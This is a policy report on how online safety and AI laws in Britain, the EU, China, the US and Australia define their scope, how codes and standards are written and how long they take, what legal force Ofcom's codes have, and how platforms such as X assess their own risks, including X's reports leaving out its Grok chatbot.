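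Australia is using the harm it wants to prevent to define which chatbots are covered. Its lower house has passed an amendment extending the Digital Duty of Care Bill to chatbots "designed to simulate emotional intimacy" and encourage dependence in place of human relationships, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. Children could still use chatbots, but services would have to protect them from this behaviour. The word "designed" may cause trouble, since a company can say it wanted a pleasant chatbot and the dependence was a side effect.

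Any definition based on online services also misses software that people run on their own computers. Someone who downloads an image model to a home computer is probably not using an internet service at all, so even the wide British definition of an AI service would not cover the images they make. Criminal law may cover such cases better. Osborne Clarke notes that the new British offences aimed at generators of intimate images and child sexual abuse material apply to individuals as well as companies.

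For online services, it is probably safest to define the law's scope broadly, by what a service can do, and then exempt harmless services. Without exemptions, the cost could be large. If 10,000 shops and councils with help chatbots each spent £1,000 on a risk assessment, the total would be £10 million (again, invented figures), mostly for chatbots that answer routine questions about deliveries and bin collections. DSIT plans to exempt chatbots "typically used in business or customer service settings" from its new measures for children.

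An exemption based on setting has the same weakness as a purpose test, because a help chatbot built on a general-purpose model may discuss any topic. California's exemption for chatbots in video games is narrower, applying only if the chatbot is limited to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A firm therefore has to restrict its product to qualify.

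## Writing the codes and standards, and how long it takes

Once a law covers a service, someone usually has to write down what compliance involves. In Britain, Ofcom does this in codes of practice, which list measures that firms can take to meet their duties. The EU's AI Act relies on codes of practice and on technical standards written by private standards bodies. Other laws contain nearly all the detail themselves.

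In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 20 October, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, said Ofcom had spent a year and a half writing roughly nine major codes, which made it look idle from outside. He said Ofcom could not get to enforcement without them because "until you have the code you cannot measure the response against it."

The Online Safety Act required Ofcom to consult the public and produce the first codes and guidance before it could enforce the duties, as Ofcom's *Time for tech firms to act* (2024) explains. Ofcom can enforce duties already in force while it updates the codes. For example, it opened its investigation of X over Grok under existing duties in January 2026, more than eight months before its new measure on intimate images took effect.

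A duty of care can also start without a code. The main duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act took effect in April 1975, eight months after the Act passed. The Digital Services Act's risk duties applied to the first large platforms ten months after the EU published the law, with no code in place.

### The record in months

The table gives intervals to the nearest month. The count starts with the White Paper of 8 April 2019 for the UK, the Commission's proposal for the EU, and the draft Bill of December 2020 for Australia. The EU statute is dated by its publication in the Official Journal. China's measures are regulations issued by government agencies, so their first interval runs from the published draft to the final text. The last column covers only the UK codes and the EU bans, where the next change is easy to date.

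| Measure | Kind | Proposal to statute | Statute to binding duty | Duty to next update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act: age checks on pornography sites | Rule | 55 | 15 | |
| Online Safety Act: illegal content | Duty | 55 | 17 | 18 |
| Online Safety Act: protection of children | Duty | 55 | 21 | about 14 |
| Digital Services Act: largest services | Duty | 22 | 10 | |
| AI Act: banned practices | Rule | 39 | 7 | 22 |
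| AI Act: general-purpose models | Mostly duty | 39 | 13 | |
| AI Act: marking AI content | Rule | 39 | 25 | |
| AI Act: high-risk uses such as recruitment | Both | 39 | 41 (originally 25) | |
| China: labelling AI content | Rule | 6 | 6 | |
| US Take It Down Act: removing intimate images | Rule | 11 | 12 | |
| Australia: codes covering AI companions | Both | 7 | 55 | |

Prescriptive rules are not generally slower to take effect than duties of care. China's labelling measures and the AI Act's bans took effect soonest after becoming law, while the AI Act's marking rule took longer than any of the British duties.

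The Online Safety Act's requirement for pornography sites to check ages is much more specific than the Act's general duties, yet it took effect only two months before the duties on illegal content. Ofcom first had to write guidance on what counts as "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom's *Important dates for online safety compliance* gives 16 January 2025 as the date the guidance was published and the next day as the date the requirement began.

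How soon a law can take effect seems to depend more on how much writing is left to do after it passes than on whether it is a duty or a rule. The AI Act's bans could start after seven months because the Act already specified what was forbidden. Its high-risk requirements depend on technical standards, most of which still do not exist.

### How Ofcom makes a code

Ofcom starts by gathering evidence about a harm and the measures that might reduce it. For the first codes, this included 21 interviews about sexualised messages sent to children. The research firm Ipsos carried them out between June 2023 and March 2024, starting before the Act passed.

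Ofcom then publishes draft measures for consultation and must assess their likely impact, including on small and micro businesses. This is difficult when data are scarce. According to DSIT's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) on the intimate-image measure, Ofcom lacked robust quantitative evidence and generally did not put a monetary value on the benefits to victims, though it gave those benefits significant weight.

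After considering the responses, Ofcom decides on the final measures and sends them to the Secretary of State, who can direct changes on limited grounds. The minister lays the code before Parliament, and either House has 40 days to object. If neither does, Ofcom can issue the code, which takes effect 21 days later.

The next table shows how many months the later stages took for three sets of measures.

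| Measures | Consultation | Considering responses and deciding | From decision to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First illegal-content codes | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Intimate-image measure | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Main package of November 2026 | 4 | 13 | at least 2 |

Considering responses and deciding took longest each time. Ofcom received more than 200 responses on the first codes, and about 50 respondents commented on the intimate-image measure. That measure recommends hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. Some warned that databases of unverified images could lead platforms to flag pictures that were not abusive. Ofcom replied in its decision and drafted guidance on how much detected content a person should review.

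Ofcom can move faster when it gives a measure priority. It consulted on the intimate-image measure and the November package in the same consultation, which opened on 30 June 2025, but confirmed the intimate-image measure in its *Statement* (2026) on 18 May, six months before the rest. DSIT attributes the fast track to strong interest from government, Parliament and others, including a public commitment by the Prime Minister in February. The fast track does not seem to have delayed the other measures. In its *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025), Ofcom had promised those decisions by autumn 2026, and it announced them on 16 November.

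The parliamentary stage can take longer than the statutory periods of 40 and 21 days, which total about two months. The minister laid the intimate-image amendment before Parliament on 1 June (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but the measure took effect only on 30 September, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*. Murray laid the main package on 16 November, so it cannot take effect before mid-January 2027, and the Christmas recess will probably delay it further.

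This procedure is poorly suited to emergencies. After the riots in Britain in summer 2024, Ofcom said it would consult in spring 2025 on crisis protocols for platforms. It opened the consultation at the end of June and made its decision a year later. The roadmap that Ofcom (2023) first published on the day the Act passed, and last updated in July 2026, gave early autumn 2026 as the expected start date for the measures. Platforms would therefore get recommended measures for handling a riot about two years after the riots that prompted them, even though Ofcom had accelerated its work on this measure too.

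Even a short change to the law can require a lot of drafting. In December 2025 the government added cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted sexual image) and encouraging serious self-harm to the Act's list of priority offences. Ofcom then had to update six sets of documents, including its codes and its guidance on risk assessment. It consulted for a month and published its decisions in June. The codes laid in November reflect the change, according to DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026).

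### The EU's codes and late standards

The AI Act required a code for general-purpose models by 2 May 2025, three months before the duties on their makers began. Independent experts led the drafting, which started in September 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. The duties still started on 2 August, so firms had 23 days to study the final code instead of three months. But the Commission could not fine them under these provisions for another year.

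The code on marking AI content took at most nine months to write, less than the table might suggest. Drafting began in November 2025, almost 16 months after the EU published the Act. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had signed the code by the time the marking duty took effect on 2 August 2026.

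Technical standards have taken much longer. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 41 months after the request, and the other standards were still in development.

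Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, says the standards are late because they are complex, the organisations writing them have limited resources, and some of the Act's requirements had no counterpart in existing international work. He adds that the committee has to build consensus and is one of the largest and most diverse in European standard-setting. Hundreds of experts argued over working methods and who could take part. Smith sees these disputes as a real conflict between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards with broad support.

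In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted an exceptional measure to speed up publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the consultation on a draft ends in approval, the standard can skip the formal vote. Comments from that consultation then have to wait for the next version, so firms may be working with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

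The EU then postponed the high-risk requirements themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before many of those requirements were due to apply. It moved the start date for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027. AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws got an extra year, until August 2028. The regulation also gave certain providers of content generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

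A draft of the amendment published by the Council of the EU gives the late standards as a reason for the changes, but there were others. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, and that several member states had yet to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also applied political pressure in July 2025 by asking for a two-year pause.

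The original proposal would have tied the start of the high-risk requirements to the availability of standards or other support tools, according to a summary published by the Austrian Parliament. That would have spared firms from complying before they had a standard to follow. It would also have given some control over the start date to the people writing the standards, some of whom work for companies that the law regulates. The final regulation sets fixed dates instead. If most standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will have to choose between postponing again and enforcing requirements without them.

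### Faster rules in China and the United States

China published draft measures on labelling AI-made content in September 2024 and issued the final text in March 2025, together with a mandatory national standard on how to apply the labels. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, so firms did not have to wait for the technical detail as they did in Europe.

China saved time partly by skipping steps that democracies have good reasons to keep. Government agencies issued the measures without a legislative vote, and the public had a month to comment. A quick process can still correct mistakes. China's rules for AI companions took effect less than seven months after the draft, yet the final version appears to have dropped the draft's human-takeover requirement.

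The US Take It Down Act needed no code for its main rule, which requires platforms to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators introduced the Bill in June 2024 and the Senate passed it that December, but it expired because the House of Representatives did not vote on it before the session ended. Congress passed a new version the following spring, and the president signed it on 19 May 2025. Congress chose to give platforms a one-year grace period after that to set up a removal process.

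### Australia's codes for AI companions

Australia's figure of 55 months needs explanation. Parliament passed the country's own Online Safety Act in 2021, before AI companions were widespread. Under that Act, industry associations draft codes and the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, decides whether to register them. The commissioner split the work into two phases and asked for the second set of codes, on pornography and other material unsuitable for children, in July 2024.

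In June 2025 she registered three of these codes and asked for stronger protections in others, including on AI companions. She registered six more in September 2025, which took effect on 9 March 2026. The obligations became binding 20 months after her initial request, close to the 21 months between the UK Act and its children's duties. Australia could bring AI companions under the codes without passing a new Act, whereas the British government had to take new powers in 2026 to cover standalone chatbots.

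### Drafting, politics and litigation

Britain's illegal-content duties took effect 71 months after the White Paper, and about three-quarters of that time passed before the Act received Royal Assent. Between the White Paper and Royal Assent, four prime ministers held office, and the government paused the Bill during a leadership contest in 2022.

Political delay also held up the drafting. Taylor Wessing's *Getting ready to regulate* notes that Ofcom could not start its full range of consultations until the Act had passed, and that it revised its 2022 roadmap because the legislation was late. Once the Act was law, Ofcom met Parliament's 18-month deadline for finalising the first codes, publishing those on illegal content four months early and finishing those on children's safety two days early.

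The largest or most influential services, called "categorised services", will have extra duties on matters such as fraudulent advertising and identity verification. Litigation has affected these duties. Ofcom had planned to publish draft codes in early 2025 but postponed them to early 2026 when it reordered its work, according to Linklaters' *Online services your online safety to do list for 2025 is here*. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, later went to court over the thresholds that decide which services are categorised.

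The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025, but Ofcom changed its plans in response to the judgment. It let services comment on its provisional decisions and published the register, along with the consultations on the extra duties, on 10 July 2026. Of the roughly 18-month delay from the original date, about 12 months came from Ofcom's own priorities and at most six from the court case and its aftermath. Ofcom expects to publish its final decisions by mid-2027 at the latest, more than eight years after the White Paper.

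More court cases may follow. Cheshire told MPs that Meta had sued Ofcom three times. In the week he gave evidence, Ofcom's head of legal was one of two lawyers in court against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. A regulator that expects such challenges has good reason to record its evidence and answer objections carefully, which may help explain why its decisions take so long. Shortening that stage could save a few months, but that time would be lost if a court quashed the code.

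### Codes and the pace of new models

AI firms release models much faster than regulators write codes. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February, GPT-4.1 and o3 in April, GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, an average of one model every two months. The intimate-image measure took 15 months from consultation to taking effect, and the November package will take at least 18. At its 2025 rate, OpenAI alone would release seven to nine models in 15 to 18 months.

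The time it takes to write a code matters more for some measures than for others. Hash matching can catch a copy of a known deepfake whichever model produced it, so new models do not make it obsolete. But it misses a new image until someone adds it to the database, and better generators make new images easier to produce. A measure that specified how to test a chatbot's replies would probably become outdated faster, because firms might withdraw the models it was designed for before it took effect.

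Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against more kinds of harm. If those measures take 15 to 19 months, they will come into force between summer and late 2028. Rules for standalone chatbots may take longer, because ministers have not yet used their new power over these chatbots, and Ofcom's July roadmap sets no dates for that work.

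## Deciding what legal force a code has

The time Ofcom takes to write its codes matters all the more because, under section 49 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service that takes the measures a code recommends for a particular duty "is to be treated as complying" with that duty. Lawyers call this kind of provision a safe harbour, as does Ofcom's *Our approach to developing Codes measures*.

Firms can take other measures instead of following the codes. Under section 50, departing from a code does not in itself make a firm liable, although a court must take the code into account where it is relevant. But departing from a code takes more work, because the firm must have particular regard to privacy and freedom of expression, and Ofcom must consider whether the alternative covers all the relevant parts of the service, such as its algorithms and moderation.

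According to the government's explanations of the codes, a firm has to prove that its alternative works, although section 49 does not state this. DSIT told Parliament in June 2026 that firms may choose other measures if they can "demonstrate equivalent compliance", and must keep a record explaining how they have met the duty. In its memorandum on crisis response measures, the government asks for "equivalent effectiveness".

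A code can turn a duty of care into a list of rules. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, a 2026 post on his internet law blog, Graham Smith points out that Schedule 4 of the Act requires code measures to be clear and detailed enough for firms to understand what they involve in practice. The codes therefore read much like rules. A firm that follows them is treated as meeting its duty, while one that tries something better has to justify it. This gives a cautious firm little reason to look beyond the code, even though the duty itself is as broad as before.

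### When the code does not cover a known risk

Suppose a social network lets users publish AI characters for others to talk to. The company's risk assessment finds that in long conversations some characters start encouraging teenagers to harm themselves. Ending each conversation after an hour would largely solve the problem but would cost £2 million a year in lost advertising. No measure in the code deals with the length of these conversations. (The case and its figures are invented.)

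Taking every code measure that applies to the service costs the company £1 million, and the company then counts as complying under section 49. The code covers moderation and complaints, so the company must act on harmful replies that people report, but it does not have to change the feature that produces them. Adding the time limit would raise its costs to £3 million without improving its legal position.

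Without the safe harbour, the company might expect a 30% chance of a £10 million fine if it did only what the code recommends, and a 5% chance if it also added the limit. Following the code alone would then cost £4 million on average, and adding the limit would reduce that to £3.5 million.

Section 49 lists the duties that a company can meet by following a code, and the duty to assess risk is not among them. The company must therefore find the problem and record it, but it can then lawfully leave the feature unchanged.

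Peers have objected to this result at least twice. In June 2025 Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, who sat on the Lords committee that scrutinises regulations, complained that the codes did not require services to address all the risks in their own assessments (Hansard, 2025). She went on to ask for an urgent amendment to the Act, according to Westminster Brief's transcript. The minister had just called the codes "the foundation, not the limit".

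That October, in a debate recorded in Hansard as *Motion to Regret* (2025), Lord Clement-Jones argued that the codes act as a ceiling on safety because platforms have an incentive to do what the codes recommend and nothing more. He said a platform might, for example, identify a new use of AI to exploit children and have no immediate obligation to address it. Ofcom recognises that services should consider children in different age groups, but Baroness Harding said it gave little or no guidance on what to consider. She argued that the safe harbour therefore meant services did not really need to consider age groups at all.

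This reading of the Act depends on section 49 protecting firms duty by duty rather than risk by risk. A court might read the section more narrowly and decide that a code cannot protect a firm that ignores a risk the code does not cover. In the question, however, Ritchie attributed the wider reading to Ofcom.

### What Ofcom's codes contain

The codes recommend measures on content moderation, user support, safer design and extra protection for children, according to UK Parliament's *Sixth Report* (2026). For search engines, they also recommend measures on removing pages from results. Some measures cover many kinds of illegal content, and others deal with a single harm such as terrorism or fraud. The children's codes add age checks and changes to the algorithms that choose what children see.

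The measure on intimate images shows how detailed a code can be. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies it to services where users can share images, if they meet one of these conditions:

- The service is at high risk of intimate image abuse and is mainly for pornography, stores or shares files, or has more than 700,000 monthly UK users.
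- The service is large and at medium or high risk.

These services should use hash matching to check publicly shared images, including those already on the service as well as new uploads. The matching should normally be "perceptual", which can also catch altered copies. When a service learns of an abusive image missing from its databases, it should take reasonable steps to add it.

The service also has to balance precision against recall. Suppose it holds 1,200 abusive copies, and the software flags 1,000 images, of which 900 are abusive. Precision is 90%, because one flag in ten is wrong, and recall is 75%, because the software missed 300 copies. Loosening the match would find more of those copies but also flag more innocent images. Ofcom recommends "an appropriate balance", a review at least every six months and a written record of how the service struck the balance, but it does not set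 figures for precision or recall.

Even this measure leaves a good deal to judgment. A firm can be sure whether it has reviewed the system within six months, but its safe harbour also depends on Ofcom accepting its balance as appropriate, which the firm cannot be sure of.

The November 2026 package goes further on child sexual abuse material. According to Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, large platforms should use technology to detect images that nobody has identified before. This could catch newly generated images, which hash matching misses. Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children* attributes the new measures to the growth of such material, helped by AI.

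According to Murray, the package also recommends checking content on pornography services for known abuse images, and checking for known terrorist material. Services should ban users who generate, share or upload child abuse content, and keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommended feeds while they assess it. Martin reports exceptions to the bans for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images, because someone might send such material to get the recipient banned.

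The detection measures apply only to content that users share publicly. Schedule 4 bars Ofcom from using its codes to recommend that services scan private messages. For encrypted groups, Ofcom's revised guidance instead lets platforms judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom accepted that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy."

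### How far the duty reaches

On 3 November 2026, two weeks before that package, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard complaints that Ofcom was doing less than the Act allows. HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025) summarises section 10 as requiring proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering illegal content. Lorna Woods had noticed that the codes kept closely to what the Act names explicitly, and suggested that Ofcom may have been "at sea" without clearer directions. Sir Jeremy Wright also thought that Ofcom could use the Act more effectively.

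Damian Collins's dispute with Ofcom over proactive scanning is about what section 10 requires. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that Parliament had expected companies to look for illegal content and act on it without waiting for a complaint. By his account, Ofcom denied in its written evidence that companies have any such obligation. On the separate complaint that it is too slow, Ofcom wrote that it has to consult, gather robust evidence, take account of human rights law and let firms respond to its decisions, in a passage quoted by Graham Smith. It added that it was "committed to finding ways to work faster".

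Both sides can find support in the wording of section 10. A duty to "prevent" people from encountering content suggests that services must do more than respond to complaints. But the measures must be proportionate, and someone must decide whether scanning is proportionate for a particular service and harm. Ofcom can make that decision in its codes without accepting that the Act already requires scanning. It has recommended scanning for known child abuse images since its first codes, and in 2026 it extended the approach to intimate images and terrorism.

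The safe harbour also limits the practical effect of Collins's reading of section 10. Even if a court adopted it, section 49 would still treat a firm that took all the recommended measures as complying, so his reading would mainly affect firms that depart from the codes. To make firms that follow the codes scan for more kinds of content, Ofcom would have to add that scanning to a code.

### The case for a safe harbour

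Ministers have defended section 49 mainly by arguing that it provides legal certainty. Baroness Lloyd, answering Clement-Jones, said that firms need to know in advance how much they must do. Removing that guidance would reduce legal certainty for services, Ofcom and users, she said, and could lead to more legal challenges that delay the Act's benefits.

Graham Smith adds the rule-of-law argument that people subject to a legal duty should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what it requires, a principle that the European Convention on Human Rights also protects. He applies this to users as well as platforms, since a platform carrying out its duties may restrict what users can say. Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, told the committee that the children's code read like "a technical document written for the companies". Smith had little sympathy for this criticism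 because, in his view, a code exists to tell companies what they have to do.

The cost to small firms is perhaps the most practical reason. The government's impact assessment for the Bill, which Graham Smith cites, estimated that the law would cover 25,000 UK providers and that 80% of them had fewer than ten staff. Many of those 20,000 small providers can follow a list of safety measures but could not easily design their own and prove that they worked.

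These arguments are strongest for risks that the code covers. They are weaker for the company with the AI characters, because it wrote the risk down itself and so knows about it. It still could not be sure how much Ofcom would expect it to do.

### How the EU treats standards and codes

EU law gives firms narrower protection. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and the Commission has listed in the Official Journal. This "presumption of conformity" applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and authorities can rebut it with evidence. For example, the maker of a recruitment system that follows a standard on record-keeping must still show in some other way that the system is accurate.

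A company that signs the AI Act's code for general-purpose models can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but signing creates no presumption that the company complies. Signing can also help a company that later breaks the law, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

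The Digital Services Act has no safe harbour like Britain's. The Commission can issue guidelines, as it did on protecting minors in July 2025, and compares platforms' measures with them, but following them does not guarantee compliance. The Act also encourages voluntary codes of conduct, such as the one on disinformation. According to its introductory text, joining a code does not in itself establish compliance, but refusing to join without a proper explanation can count against a platform.

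| Document | Effect of following it | Risks it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom code | The law treats the firm as complying | Following the code is still enough, on Ofcom's reading |
| AI Act harmonised standard | Authorities presume compliance | The Act's requirements still apply |
| AI Act code for general-purpose models | The firm can use it to demonstrate compliance | The Act's requirements still apply |
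| Digital Services Act guidelines or voluntary code | Helps the firm's case but guarantees nothing | The duty still applies |

A very large platform in the EU that discovered the problem with AI characters would therefore have to reduce it if the problem amounted to a systemic risk. This duty is wider, but it leaves the platform less certain about when it has done enough.

### Narrowing the safe harbour

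One alternative is to make the code a minimum. Every firm would take the measures that apply to it, and do more if its own assessment showed that a serious risk remained. This would remove the ceiling that Clement-Jones described, but it would also make the code compulsory, so a firm with a better method would have to use the recommended one as well.

Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, if prosecutors prove that an employer broke a relevant provision of an approved code, the court treats the employer as having breached its duty unless the employer shows that it complied in some other way. The Act has no corresponding provision that an employer who follows the code has met its duty.

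Under comply-or-explain, a firm either follows each provision or publishes its reasons for departing from it. Large companies listed in London already report on their governance in this way. The Online Safety Act partly works like this. Firms must record and explain their alternatives to the code's measures, but a firm that follows the code does not have to explain anything about risks the code leaves out. A legislator could require an explanation for those risks too, and the regulator would then have to read the explanations and challenge the empty ones.

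Ritchie's proposal would deal with the gap more directly, by requiring firms to mitigate the risks they have identified. But a firm could then reduce its obligations by identifying fewer risks, so the law would also have to cover risks that a competent assessment would have found.

Limiting the safe harbour to the risks a code covers, as the AI Act's presumption does, would have much the same effect and depend less on the firm being candid. Parliament could keep the full safe harbour for small, low-risk services, so that a volunteer running a gardening forum could still rely on the list but a large platform launching an AI feature could not.

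None of these changes would set out what a firm should do in an emergency. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to the committee in October 2026, Ofcom's online safety director suggested giving Ofcom a power to order a service to take interim action in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards (Griffiths, 2026). If Parliament wanted that power to cover risks that no code addresses, it would have to let Ofcom use it against firms that section 49 treats as complying.

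## Making firms assess their own risks, and checking the result

The safe harbour for firms that follow Ofcom's codes does not cover risk assessment. The assessment also affects what else a service must do, because some code measures apply only to services at medium or high risk of a particular harm. A firm that rates itself low risk can avoid the cost of those measures, so the regulator needs a way to check the rating.

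### Ofcom's four steps

Ofcom's guidance on illegal content sets out four steps:

1. Identify the kinds of illegal content to assess, such as terrorism, fraud and intimate image abuse. The firm has to consider each kind separately.
2. Assess how likely each kind is to appear on the service and how much harm it could do, then rate the risk as high, medium, low or negligible.
3. Choose measures to reduce the risks, put them in place and record them.
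4. Report the results to senior managers, monitor whether the measures work, and review the assessment at least once a year.

For the second step, Ofcom publishes Risk Profiles to help firms see which of their features tend to lead to which harms. A firm must also use its own evidence, such as complaints and data on its users' ages. A large firm may need more evidence, such as product tests or advice from outside experts.

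Services that children are likely to use must carry out a second assessment, covering content harmful to children. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin* gave 24 July 2025 as the deadline for the first children's assessments. Firms must keep a record of each assessment and give it to Ofcom on request. Most do not have to publish anything, but some categorised services will have to publish summaries.

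### The EU's yearly cycle

The Digital Services Act requires similar work from the largest services, along with an outside audit and publication. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, described the process in its second yearly report on systemic risks.

Under Article 34, a service must assess its systemic risks every year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The assessment must consider the service's design, how its systems work, including recommendation algorithms, moderation and advertising, and how people use them.

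Article 35 requires the service to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. The Act lists possible measures, including changes to the service's design, age checks and prominent markings on deepfakes, but largely leaves the choice to the service.

Under Article 37, the service pays an independent auditor to check each year whether it has met its duties. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The service then has a month to set out what it has done about the auditor's recommendations, or why it has not followed them.

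Article 42 requires the service to publish its risk assessments and audits, including any assessment it made before launching a new feature. The service can remove confidential information first.

### What a "low risk" rating has to show

Suppose a large social network adds a tool that lets users edit any photo by typing what they want changed. People make five million edits a day. One request in a hundred, or 50,000 a day, asks for a sexualised image of a real person, and the network's filter blocks 90% of those. The filter therefore misses harmful requests equal to only 0.1% of all edits, but that is 5,000 harmful images a day, or about 1.8 million a year. (All these figures are invented.)

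The network could truthfully write that 99.9% of edits are harmless, but that would not justify a "low" rating, because the harm also depends on the number of edits, how far the images spread and how they affect the people in them. Halving the number of misses would still leave 2,500 missed images a day.

Complaints would be a poor guide too. If one victim in a hundred found the image and reported it, the network would receive 50 such reports a day. If it also received 100,000 reports a day about other things, those 50 would make up about 0.05% of the total. A team that judged the reach of a harm by its share of reports would conclude that this one hardly mattered.

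The network could get better evidence before the launch. Testers could send the tool a few thousand harmful requests, in several languages and with the euphemisms people use, and count how many succeed. The network could then release the tool to 1% of its users. At the same rates, those users would make about 50 harmful images a day, enough to show within a week that the filter needed work.

### How X rated its own risks

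In its third annual report, X (2025) assessed 13 areas of risk. It first rated each risk as if it had no safeguards, based on how likely and severe the harm was, how many users it affected and whether it could be reversed. It then graded its own safeguards and combined the two ratings to get the remaining risk. The table gives four results. "Managed" is a better grade than "defined".

| Harm | Risk without safeguards | Grade for safeguards | Remaining risk |
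|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Critical | Defined | High |
| Illegal hate speech | Critical | Managed | Medium |
| Gender-based violence, including intimate images | High | Defined | Medium |
| Child sexual abuse material | High | Managed | Low |

X accepted that child sexual abuse material was at least likely to appear and that nothing could undo the harm to a child. Its low rating depended on judging the material's reach to be moderate and giving its own safeguards the better grade. X judged the reach to be moderate because users reported the material less than other content, although it admitted that reports are not "a perfect measure".

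Changing either judgement would apparently have raised the rating to medium. If X had graded its safeguards "defined", the ratings would have matched those for gender-based violence. If it had rated reach high, the material would have been at least as severe as terrorist content, and the risk without safeguards would have been critical. X's method turns a critical risk with "managed" safeguards into a medium one, as the hate speech row shows.

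The judgement about reach looks especially weak, because people who go looking for this material are unlikely to report it. X has substantial safeguards, such as scanning uploads for known abuse images and suspending the accounts that post them. But the scan misses new images, including any that an AI editor makes. The published report also omits most of the counts behind its ratings, such as how many accounts X suspended, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

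X wrote in its report that generative AI made people more likely to create illegal content, "which may then be disseminated on our Platform", and that its rules applied however someone had made an image. X was describing AI images as something users bring to the platform. The report never mentions Grok, X's built-in chatbot, which users were asking to undress people in photos by the end of 2025.

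In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) summarised a forthcoming study in which she found that none of X's three annual reports had mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. To judge whether X could legitimately leave Grok out, she drew on corporate law and examined the legal and technical links between them. She concluded that Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's own service or a "related system", so X should have assessed it.

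Article 34 covers a service's related systems but does not specify exactly which ones, a problem Hacker and colleagues also raise. Vergnolle wants the European Commission to use its investigation of X to set clear limits, so that platforms cannot leave out integrated services as they please. The Commission says in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* that the investigation will also cover whether X carried out the required assessment before it launched Grok's functions.

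Vergnolle's second finding is that X's reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of age checks and minors' access to the platform. This leaves out children who have never used X but whose photos other people edit there. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as low risk. Vergnolle argues that X underestimated the risk and therefore failed to take measures that matched the danger Grok posed.

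She also found weak safeguards in Grok itself. According to press reports of internal documents, its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By one estimate, Grok had 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year.

X's latest report covers the year to June 2025, so it could not have described what happened that winter. But the Act requires services to assess foreseeable harm, and X had some warning. In the report's section on gender-based violence, X wrote that incidents on and off the platform had shown how generative AI could make such abuse more likely. In the section on child sexual abuse material, it wrote that no particular incident had changed the risk.

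### What other reviews found

Platforms other than X have also published weak risk assessments. ECNL, a European civil-society group, reviewed the reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X published between 2023 and 2025. It checked them against the Digital Services Act and established standards for human rights impact assessments, according to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*. Each report was more than 100 pages long, but ECNL (2026) found them too vague to answer some central questions about the platforms' effects on fundamental rights. The later reports were better organised and easier to read.

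Readers also cannot safely compare one platform's ratings with another's. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) covers eight platforms' reports, released between August 2024 and January 2025. Facebook and Instagram, which share an owner, used the same method, but every other platform used its own. According to the paper, regulators had given no guidance on which method to follow.

The news site Tech Policy Press reviewed the 2025 reports and found surprisingly little new discussion of generative AI's risks as a whole, with Google as an exception, according to PYMNTS. The reports tended to mention AI only in connection with specific problems, such as "nudifier" apps.

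The European Board for Digital Services drew on reports from 23 platforms and two search engines, and some of the companies named risks from AI. Google listed the use of generative AI to help offenders groom or blackmail minors. Pornhub listed AI-made content showing illegal acts, and online marketplaces described realistic fake reviews. But in the passages the Board cites, Google and Pornhub do not say how often these things happen. The Board stated that it had not judged whether any company had complied.

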